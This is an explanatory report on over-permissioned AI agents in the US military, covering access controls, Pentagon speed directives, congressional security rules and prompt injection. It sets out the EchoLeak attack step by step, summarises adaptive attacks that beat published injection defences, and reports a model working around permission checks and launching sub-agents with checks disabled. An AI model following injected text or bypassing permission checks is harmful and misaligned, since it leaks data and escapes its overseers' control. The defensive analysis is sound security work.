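# Over-permissioned AI agents in the military: competitive liability or advantage?

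## What is an over-permissioned AI agent, and what normally limits its access?

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025) is connecting AI agents to more of its data and networks. Supporters of wide access argue that it will win the race with China, because agents that reach more data let a military plan and act sooner. As the Department of War (2026) wrote in its January AI strategy memo, "speed wins". Critics argue that wide access helps China, because whoever takes control of an agent can use everything the agent can reach.

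An AI agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions toward a goal, using the tools, data and credentials it has been given. It is over-permissioned when it can read, change or send more than its task requires, even if it has no more access than the person who started it.

Agents are no longer rare in the US military. GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial models, opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, according to a senior official quoted in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there within the first five months, according to the Department of War's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The dispute depends on how much data each agent can open, which neither figure measures.

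### The parts of an agent and the permissions it can hold

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. A user types a task in ordinary language, such as finding mentions of an event in recent emails and saving a summary of what happened. The program that hosts the model passes it the request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a structured call, such as a mailbox search for a certain word. The host program runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

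That loop involves five components. The model picks the next step. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as database queries, file operations, command-line programs and an email client. Data sources supply documents, records and web pages, while memory holds notes from earlier steps or sessions. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that other systems use to identify the agent and decide what it may do. The host program usually holds the credentials and, unless another check prevents it, presents them for any call the model produces.

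A permission is a rule that lets a particular account perform a particular operation on a particular object. An agent may have permission to read data, to write (which includes changing and deleting), to execute programs, to send information elsewhere, or to delegate work to other agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat every such operation as needing authorisation, including low-risk reads, in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The combination of permissions matters a good deal, because an agent that can read sensitive files but send nothing has few ways to leak them until it is given an email tool.

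Delegation, the least familiar of these permissions, lets a main agent split a task among sub-agents, each with its own memory and sometimes its own credentials. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, including the network analysts. In a well-built system, according to Surapani and colleagues, authority shrinks at every handover, so a sub-agent never holds more than the agent above it passed on. Where designers omit this limit, every agent on the team may have as much access as the most privileged one.

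### Least privilege, blast radius and the confused deputy

In a hypothetical case, a supply officer at an army depot asks an agent which spare parts her brigade will run short of next month. The agent needs 200 supply records to answer. For convenience, it runs under the officer's login, which, after fifteen years of postings, opens 200,000 files and an email account.

| Permission | What the task requires | What the agent inherits |
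|---|---|---|
| Read | 200 supply records | 200,000 files and a mailbox |
| Write | One draft report | Every file the officer may edit |
| Execute | One stock calculation | Any program her account may run |
| Send | Nothing | Email to anyone, on the base or off it |
| Delegate | Nothing | Sub-agents under the same login |

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, the depot agent would have its own login, with access to only the 200 records and the draft report. It would be unable to open 999 out of every 1,000 files that the officer can open.

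Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker can reach after compromising one account or agent. For the narrow version of the depot agent, that is 200 records and a draft. The version with the officer's login exposes the 200,000 files and the mailbox, plus whatever the attacker can then reach by using a password somebody saved in a spreadsheet or by sending attachments to colleagues who open anything from her address.

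An attacker can get at all this without stealing the login. Suppose a parts supplier who has no right to see the files sends the officer a delivery note that asks for the brigade's full stock list by return email. The officer would ignore the request, but the agent may treat it as part of its instructions and use the officer's access to send the list. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

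Surapani and colleagues argue that agents bring this old problem back because the user who asks, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate entities. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, can alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and they give plausible everyday examples, such as a calendar bot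 that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Least privilege is sensible but hard to apply to an agent, which is part of the reason people let agents inherit a user's whole login. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed job. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user tells to post a comment on item 745 in a software project's issue tracker. The agent should be allowed to open that item, write in its comment box and touch nothing else, but nobody can know this until the user has typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the right permissions change. Wiping the agent's working context between tasks would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had gathered so far.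 Working out the correct permissions automatically, from a vague request and with untrusted text already in the context, remains a research problem, while handing over the user's login takes no effort.

### Clearances, networks and approvals

The military applied a form of least privilege to people long before it had AI agents. To see a secret document, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance only makes someone eligible for access, as ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared staff, explains. For need to know, someone must determine that the recipient requires the specific information for an authorised government function, according to NIST's *need-to-know* glossary entry, which takes its definition from a presidential order on classified information. Especially sensitive information is held in compartments and special access programs, which add further controls.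 Fraunhofer's *Need To Know*, a collection of definitions, includes an American one that treats need to know and least privilege as the same idea, with the first term generally applied to people and the second to processes.

An agent fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is a process that does a person's work. The depot agent inherits the access that the supply officer accumulated over many years for other jobs, and no security officer considers whether the agent needs to know the contents of a given file.

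Separate networks limit an agent's access more strictly. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must still protect. SIPRNet carries secret data and JWICS top secret data. Each network has its own terminals and servers, and encryption keeps its traffic separate from the others'. Files can move between networks only through a controlled transfer point, called a cross-domain solution, where software or a trained reviewer checks each file's type and classification label, removes hidden content and blocks any file that fails. Some transfer points let data move only from an unclassified network to a secret one.

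This separation keeps the damage an agent can do within one level. An agent on NIPRNet cannot open a file on SIPRNet, however over-permissioned it is. But the separation doesn't limit access within a level, so an agent on the secret network that inherits its user's login can open every secret file the user can. That gap will matter more as models spread. James Mazol, the official Harper quoted, said the Pentagon would put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on the controlled unclassified network, SIPRNet, JWICS and into special access programs. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the department began a pilot in October 2026 that will use AI to manage classification, so the labels that all these controls depend on may also come to depend partly on AI.

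Much military data now sits with commercial cloud providers, whose services the Pentagon grades by Impact Level. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and Level 5 is for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems. (The Pentagon folded Levels 1 and 3 into neighbouring levels.) Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An Impact Level applies to the place where data is stored and doesn't determine which files there a given agent should open.

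A system normally needs an authorization to operate, or ATO, before it runs on a government network. NIST's *authorization to operate* entry defines this as a senior official's decision to explicitly accept the risk of running the system, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The process involves deciding how sensitive the system is, choosing and installing the controls, and having assessors test them. It can be slow. CSET's *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the process a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly. The Pentagon has replaced the framework behind it with one that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring, as described in MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The ATO still appears in the official chart of the new framework, the DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk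 Management Construct*.

An ATO is valuable because a named person is accountable for the risk. It is less suited to agents because it applies to a system, while an agent's behaviour depends on the tasks users give it later and the documents it reads while doing them. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the decision made again at every tool call, based on whose authority the agent is using, for which task and on which object. They identify this kind of runtime enforcement as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

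### Why agents revive "need to share"

Need to know can prevent agencies from combining related information, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this problem notorious. CIA officers had learned by March 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but no one put him on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, concluded in 2004 that agencies had held pieces of the plot without putting them together, and it urged them to replace the culture of need to know with one of need to share. Under need to share, information should spread to people who might combine it with other information, even when nobody can say beforehand who they are. Agencies opened databases to one another as a result, but reconsidered after 2010, when an army analyst copied hundreds of thousands of documents and gave them to WikiLeaks.

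Agents create a new argument for sharing information, because they tend to do better work with more context. The depot agent can calculate from its 200 records that the brigade will run out of brake pads. It might also find out why, and which depot has pads to spare, if it could read maintenance logs, road reports and the officer's correspondence with suppliers. The useful file could be any of the 200,000. A human analyst would take months to look through them and an agent might need an afternoon, so the old objection that nobody has time to read it all is much weaker. Christodorescu and colleagues write that any policy for an agent has to settle a trade-off between more access for better performance and less access for least privilege.

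The Australian Signals Directorate and allied agencies, including the US National Security Agency, advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon. Read literally, the advice would rule out most of what the Pentagon plans to do with agents on SIPRNet and JWICS.

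### Four routes of exploitation

An adversary can exploit an agent's access in four main ways. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in the agent's input, as the supplier did in the delivery note, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or malicious material in the data that a model learns from or consults. In model theft, the attacker copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, or imitates the model by training another on its answers, which engineers call distillation. In exfiltration, an attacker who controls an agent uses its valid login to move data out of a protected system without authority, so the leak looks like the work of an insider.

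## Which limits have the Pentagon's speed directives loosened?

An attacker who takes over an agent can reach only what rules and approvals let the agent reach. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership declared many of these to be obstacles. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, set out the new policy in the Department of War strategy memo of 9 January. He made it harder for officials to refuse requests for data, told offices to accept one another's security approvals sooner, and set a 30-day target for fielding new models. He did not repeal any law or clearance rule, and the memo contains no instruction to give an agent more access than its task requires.

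| Subject | What Hegseth ordered | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | A monthly Barrier Removal Board that may waive non-statutory requirements | Every requirement that comes from a statute |
| Data | The chief AI office may direct the release of any department data, and officials who deny its requests must justify the denial within seven days | Release only to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines |
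| Networks | Faster cross-domain data access | The transfer points between networks |
| Approvals | Rapid ATO reciprocity | The ATO itself |
| Models | New models in use within 30 days of public release | Security testing, with less time for it |
| Agents | Two projects, Agent Network and Enterprise Agents | A call for "rapid and secure" development in the second project |

### The Barrier Removal Board

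The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. It can waive any requirement not imposed by statute and pass other obstacles up the hierarchy for a quick decision. Hegseth listed obstacles including ATOs, testing, certification, contracting and limits on data sharing, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". "We are blowing up these barriers," he said in a speech at SpaceX the same month, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the same speech, he defined responsible AI as, in part, AI "employed securely and within the laws".

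Whether the board can waive a rule depends on where the rule comes from. Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, but the detailed steps of an ATO come largely from executive-branch policy, so much of the process can be waived. Need to know is a harder case because it comes from a presidential order. It is literally non-statutory, but a board inside one department presumably cannot set aside an order that binds the whole executive branch.

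No public evidence so far shows that the board has waived a security requirement. The fullest account of its work is an August 2026 article by the AI policy specialists Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They credit the Pentagon with removing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but name no security rule among them. That omission is weak evidence that no such waiver exists, because the memo doesn't require the board to publish its decisions. Still, any claim that the Pentagon has waived its security rules for agents is an inference from the board's powers.

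The loss of people who test AI systems is better documented, and it can weaken test requirements that formally remain in force. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

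### The seven-day rule for data

Under the data clause, each part of the Pentagon had 30 days to give the Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, a catalogue of its data, its system interfaces and how to access them, at every classification level. Intelligence data was to receive parallel treatment. The CDAO can then direct the release of anything in the catalogues. An official who denies one of its requests must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who either resolves the matter or sends it to the deputy secretary.

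Suppose the CDAO asks a logistics command for fifteen years of maintenance logs so a team can build an agent like the one at the supply depot. The officer in charge of the logs thinks two years would be enough. He can release everything without explanation, but if he refuses, he has a week to justify the refusal to an under secretary who also oversees the Barrier Removal Board and receives monthly reports on the AI projects' speed. He may well have a good case, but most officers in his position will probably release the logs.

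Hegseth justifies the rule by saying that much of the department's data is stuck in separate programmes where nobody else can use it. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said in the speech that Lopez reported. Counterintelligence officers, by contrast, worry that forced sharing lets one spy collect more.

The surviving phrase, "cleared users with valid purpose", resembles the old requirement for both a clearance and a need to know, but the memo lets an office with orders to accelerate AI overrule the people who hold the data and know why it is sensitive. Hegseth did not define a valid purpose or say whether an agent counts as a user. In practice, an agent that runs under a person's login gains access whenever that person does, so a rule about human users can increase the damage an agent could do without mentioning agents.

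He also told the CDAO and the chief information officer to use their authority to speed up cross-domain data access, the movement of data between networks of different classification. The memo does not specify a method. Officials could buy faster filters for the transfer points, with little loss of security, or let more kinds of file through with fewer checks. Classification came under similar pressure in October, when the Pentagon justified its AI classification pilot by saying outdated procedures were "endangering" its mission, DefenseScoop reported.

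### Borrowed approvals and the 30-day target

ATO reciprocity means that one office accepts a security approval another office has already granted, instead of repeating the review. This often makes sense for ordinary software, since the second review tends to cover the same code. But much of an agent's risk comes from what an office connects it to. A navy office might approve a document-search agent that reads equipment manuals. If an army command then relies on that approval and connects the agent to personnel files and email, the agent could do far more damage than it could in the setup the navy reviewed.

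There is little sign that reciprocity has become rapid. A single authorization can take twelve to eighteen months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a timeline under six months. "Reciprocity" often still meant redoing the whole review. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a review of a fixed configuration is often out of date before it is finished, so the Pentagon should make provisional approvals with continuous monitoring the default for models that change every few months. They would pair this with a separate, independent test of whether the model does what its vendor claims, and they would not relax that test for speed.

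Hegseth told the CDAO to agree on a schedule with vendors under which the latest models could be in use within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A new model can change how an agent behaves even if the agent's permissions stay the same. An agent that ignored planted instructions might follow them after an update, and testers would have at most 30 days to find out before the target date.

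Here too, practice has lagged behind the order. In January Hegseth said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the GenAI.mil platform later that month. It arrived on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval came "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so at least one security check remained in place after the memo. However, a vendor's first product probably takes the longest to approve, and later updates may pass much faster.

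### Agent projects, metrics and contracts

Two of the memo's seven "pace-setting projects" directly concern agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Enterprise Agents covers office work, and its task is to produce a playbook for other teams building agents.

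All seven projects were to hold a first demonstration within six months, by early July. The Pentagon missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what data the battle-management agents can open or whether each agent has its own login.

The memo's performance measures may matter more than its waivers. Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but none for security. He said future funding would depend mainly on the usage and mission figures. If a programme manager restricts an agent to 200 records, it may answer fewer questions and attract fewer users, and the figures used to set her budget will not include any harm the restriction prevented.

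Hegseth also targeted limits imposed by vendors, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, Vincent reported. By October a group of 17 former officials was asking an appeals court to reconsider a later decision that they said would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). The dispute is about what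 the military may do with a model, so even a complete win for a vendor would not necessarily change which files an agent can read.

### What "imperfect alignment" covers

Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but the CDAO's lexicon describes it as a measure of whether AI models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. Under that definition, Hegseth was comparing the risk of moving too slowly with the risk that a model will pursue the wrong goals on its own. The sentence does not mention adversaries who steer an agent, poison its data or steal its credentials. The rest of the memo describes adversaries as rivals to outpace, never as attackers of the Pentagon's own agents, although a classified annex may cover the subject. Critics can fairly object to the omission,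 but Hegseth did not write that the Pentagon should accept exploitation by China in exchange for speed.

*Off Target* (2026), a March working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the sentence more carefully. It calls the urgency of the January strategy "appropriate" but argues that alignment will matter more as models improve, because the main constraint on military AI will shift from what the models can do to whether commanders can trust them.

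They give several reasons why misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability. A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, but if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, extra capability makes it better at hitting them. The fault can also stay hidden during testing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Newer models may recognise a test. In some alignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated that it might be under test over 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor.

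CNAS treats adversary compromise as a separate but overlapping problem, since a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one and many of the same defences work against both. According to CNAS, organisations now tend to limit the data they give analysis systems, deny planning systems the authority to execute decisions, and run cyber tools in isolated environments. It expects growing pressure to relax all of these limits, because better models gain more from wider access.

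They recommend exercises in which a red team (a group that plays the attacker) receives the access a misaligned model would have, such as the ability to read and send email or open code repositories, and then looks for ways to do harm without being stopped. The Pentagon could use the same exercise to measure the damage from a hijacked agent, because the red team would have the same permissions whether the model was misaligned or an outsider had hijacked it.

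### The June memorandum

President Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered them to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make frontier models broadly available "without delay". Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to set up joint exchanges of AI data and models, accessible across multiple enclaves (separately protected parts of a network). These exchanges go further towards need to share than the January memo's model or ATO clauses, because they are meant to let several agencies use the same data and models.

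Trump paired the order with security duties on the same timetable. Officials had until 3 October to draft a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices, submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and partner with companies to counter theft, including "malicious distillation attacks". He also required "rigorous security and functionality measures" for AI that the agencies adopt. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum mandates deploying new models within a month, but its text contains no such deadline, and the 30-day target comes from Hegseth.

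The memorandum rescinded its 2024 predecessor, issued under President Biden, and the guidance based on it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the new text's references to civil liberties as "lip service". Trump did order new security guardrails, which makes it harder to argue that he simply removed them in that area, but their strength depends on documents that officials had not yet written when he signed.

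### What Congress required

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so it cannot waive the AI security requirements in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must specifically address prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering and model extraction, which include many of the risks that Hegseth's sentence on alignment omits. Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on gaps in existing security, including the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation.

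In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and sets requirements for contractors. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. But the Pentagon must also weigh the benefit of each added safeguard against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so an official who wants looser rules can also cite the statute.

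*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) sets a slower schedule for assessing AI. It requires the Pentagon to form a model-assessment team by 1 June 2026, finish a standard assessment framework a year later, and assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. An agent that a dozen planners use on a secret network could therefore fall outside this assessment, however much data it can read. Hundreds of thousands of agents may also be in service for well over a year before the framework exists.

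According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), other sections of the act impose mandatory timelines on the officials who grant ATOs for cloud services, which favours speed. But they also bar the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a certification, and require intelligence agencies to write testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments.

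Courtney, a navy engineering officer, contrasts Hegseth's "wartime speeds" with the act's binding security requirements in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers, who have to satisfy both. The legal publication Lawfare sees less conflict, at least over cybersecurity, because Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes secure use. But it says the Pentagon may apply the assessment framework with less attention to safety than the act's wording suggests.

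One weakness of the act is that Sections 1512 and 1513 require the Pentagon to write rules but don't themselves limit how much an agent may read or send. The board can't waive the requirement to have a security policy, because Congress set it, but the board could argue that a detailed rule inside the policy is the department's own and can be waived. The Pentagon has also been slow to comply. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August it had not set up the assessment team, a planned testing sandbox or a steering committee on advanced AI, although the deadlines for all three had passed.

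### Deployment and the Five Eyes warning

Deployment has moved faster than the safeguards. Press reports say more than 103,000 agents were built in about five weeks with Agent Designer, a tool on GenAI.mil, and by May the Pentagon was counting hundreds of thousands. Many of these agents probably handle only simple tasks. The platform's version of ChatGPT handles unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration, and staff can use it to automate routine jobs like filling out travel forms, according to Vincent. ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini are approved there for Impact Level 5, which excludes secret data.

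On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has not expanded its testing staff or infrastructure to match. A vendor agreement lets a model run on a network but does not determine which files an agent built on that model can open, and the Pentagon has published no figures on agents' file access.

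The same day, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the NSA, published their warning against giving agents "broad or unrestricted access". They recommend agents for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and the Pentagon's Agent Network falls well outside that category because it has a role in kill chains.

Their hypothetical procurement agent, whose broad permissions nobody reviewed after launch, also shows why such a breach can last. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust whatever it does. An attacker who gains its privileges triggers no alert. Because every action carries the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

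A borrowed ATO could repeat the one-time check in that story, and a network of cooperating agents could repeat the misplaced trust. The agencies' recommendations address both problems. They want each agent to have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends, and a central service to recheck its authority at every request. They also recommend that a human approve actions that are hard to reverse, and that organisations start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access in phases as evidence about its behaviour accumulates.

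The agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature. This is nearly the opposite of Hegseth's instruction to treat barriers as operational risks, but the Pentagon is free to ignore it. The advice could gain force, because Trump's June memorandum gives the NSA's director a role in writing the baseline security practices and standard testing methods for national security AI.

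## How can an adversary steer an agent through the text it reads?

To try prompt injection, an attacker needs only some text that the agent will read, such as the parts supplier's delivery note.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

When the depot agent opens that note, its host program combines the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question, a description of each tool and the note into one long text for the model. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers insert markers to show where a document begins, and they train the model to prioritize the user's instructions. But the model has only learned a tendency to respect those markers, and nothing in the software forces it to do so.

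David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many security engineers know how to prevent SQL injection and assume that prompt injection resembles it. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it and perhaps return every record. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

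A language model has no such blank, and an agent could hardly do its job with one, because the supply officer wants it to act on what it reads. If a delivery note gives a new arrival date, the agent should change its forecast. The agent has to interpret the words to tell a date it should use from a request it should ignore, and a skilful writer can mislead it.

Developers can make this harder by labelling outside text as data or by training models not to follow instructions inside it. David C recommends such measures but warns against any product that claims to stop injection altogether. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could have fixed Hardy's compiler by making it check whose authority it was using, but David C argues that developers can only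 reduce the risk in a language model. He writes that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He also worries that protections will come late, as they did for SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The Pentagon has also deployed its agents quickly, so it could face the same expensive repairs.

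### EchoLeak, from email to leak

The best-documented case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a user's data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the public disclosure.

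The email looked like normal business correspondence and had no malicious attachment. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers had phrased theirs as requests to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through.

Copilot could read every email and file that the employee could. When the employee later asked it an ordinary question about work, Copilot would search for relevant material, retrieve the attacker's email, and place it in the same text as the company's internal documents. It would then follow the email's instructions and pick out the most sensitive details in that text.

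Copilot had no permission to send email, so the instructions made it write the details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image automatically, and that request delivered the data. Microsoft had two safeguards at this stage. A filter removed external links from answers, but it missed one link format. The software also refused to load images from unapproved websites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which acted as a second confused deputy by fetching the attacker's address for them.

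The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer pointed to an outside message.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. EchoLeak shows that injection could defeat several safeguards in a widely used product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection that could extract data from a production system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, although most of those attacks needed the victim to click a link.

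The most awkward feature of EchoLeak for the military is that Copilot stayed within its permissions. It opened only files the employee was entitled to open, so an auditor comparing those files with the employee's access rights would have found nothing wrong.

### Why permissions decide the damage

Willison calls the combination that makes such theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, although other kinds of harm may remain. Even with the same model and the same hostile delivery note, the outcome depends heavily on how the depot agent is configured.

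| Depot agent's access | Worst result of a hostile delivery note |
|---|---|
| 200 records, one draft, no outward channel | A misleading draft |
| 200 records, one draft, email | A leak of 200 records |
| Officer's files, no outward channel | False or missing entries in any file she may edit |
| Officer's files, mailbox and email | A leak of 200,000 files, plus messages to colleagues in her name |

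David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the agent can call. On that assumption, cutting the depot agent's access from 200,000 files to 200 reduces what one successful injection can expose by a factor of 1,000. To get the same reduction in expected losses by improving the model instead, a developer would have to make it 1,000 times harder to fool. The comparison is crude because it treats all files as equally sensitive, and the 200 may include the ones an enemy most wants.

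The limits also have to be set where the model can't override them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and a few in which it launched sub-agents with the checks disabled. These and similar incidents made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish its user's task. Still, a model can disregard an instruction in its prompt to open only supply records, so the agent's login should give it access to those records alone.

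An agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, according to a simple rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and another developer. Once the depot agent opens a supplier's note, it could do only what the supplier may do, which is close to nothing. Designs that restrict tool calls can put versions of this rule into practice, but they make the agent somewhat less useful. The loss is large in intelligence work. An agent that reads an intercepted Chinese message would have the privileges of a Chinese officer, so it could not compare the message with secret American files, which is probably what the analyst wanted it to do.

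### What determined attackers achieved

Wide access would be much less dangerous if developers could make injection fail almost every time. Several teams have published defences that seemed to come close, but they usually tested these defences on a fixed set of known attacks. A buyer can learn little from those tests about how well a defence would work against an opponent who studies it first.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their automated attacks, a program proposed some text, scored how close it came to success, and altered the promising versions for the next round. In one variant, a language model made the alterations. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences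 by hand.

Attack success rates near zero had been reported for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model's attention on its user. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on example attacks, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.

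A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when they took its design into account.

Separate detectors that screen text before or after the model did little better. Three of the four let through over 90 per cent of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Many successful attacks presented the harmful step as a routine requirement of the user's task, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many innocent messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop some careless attackers.

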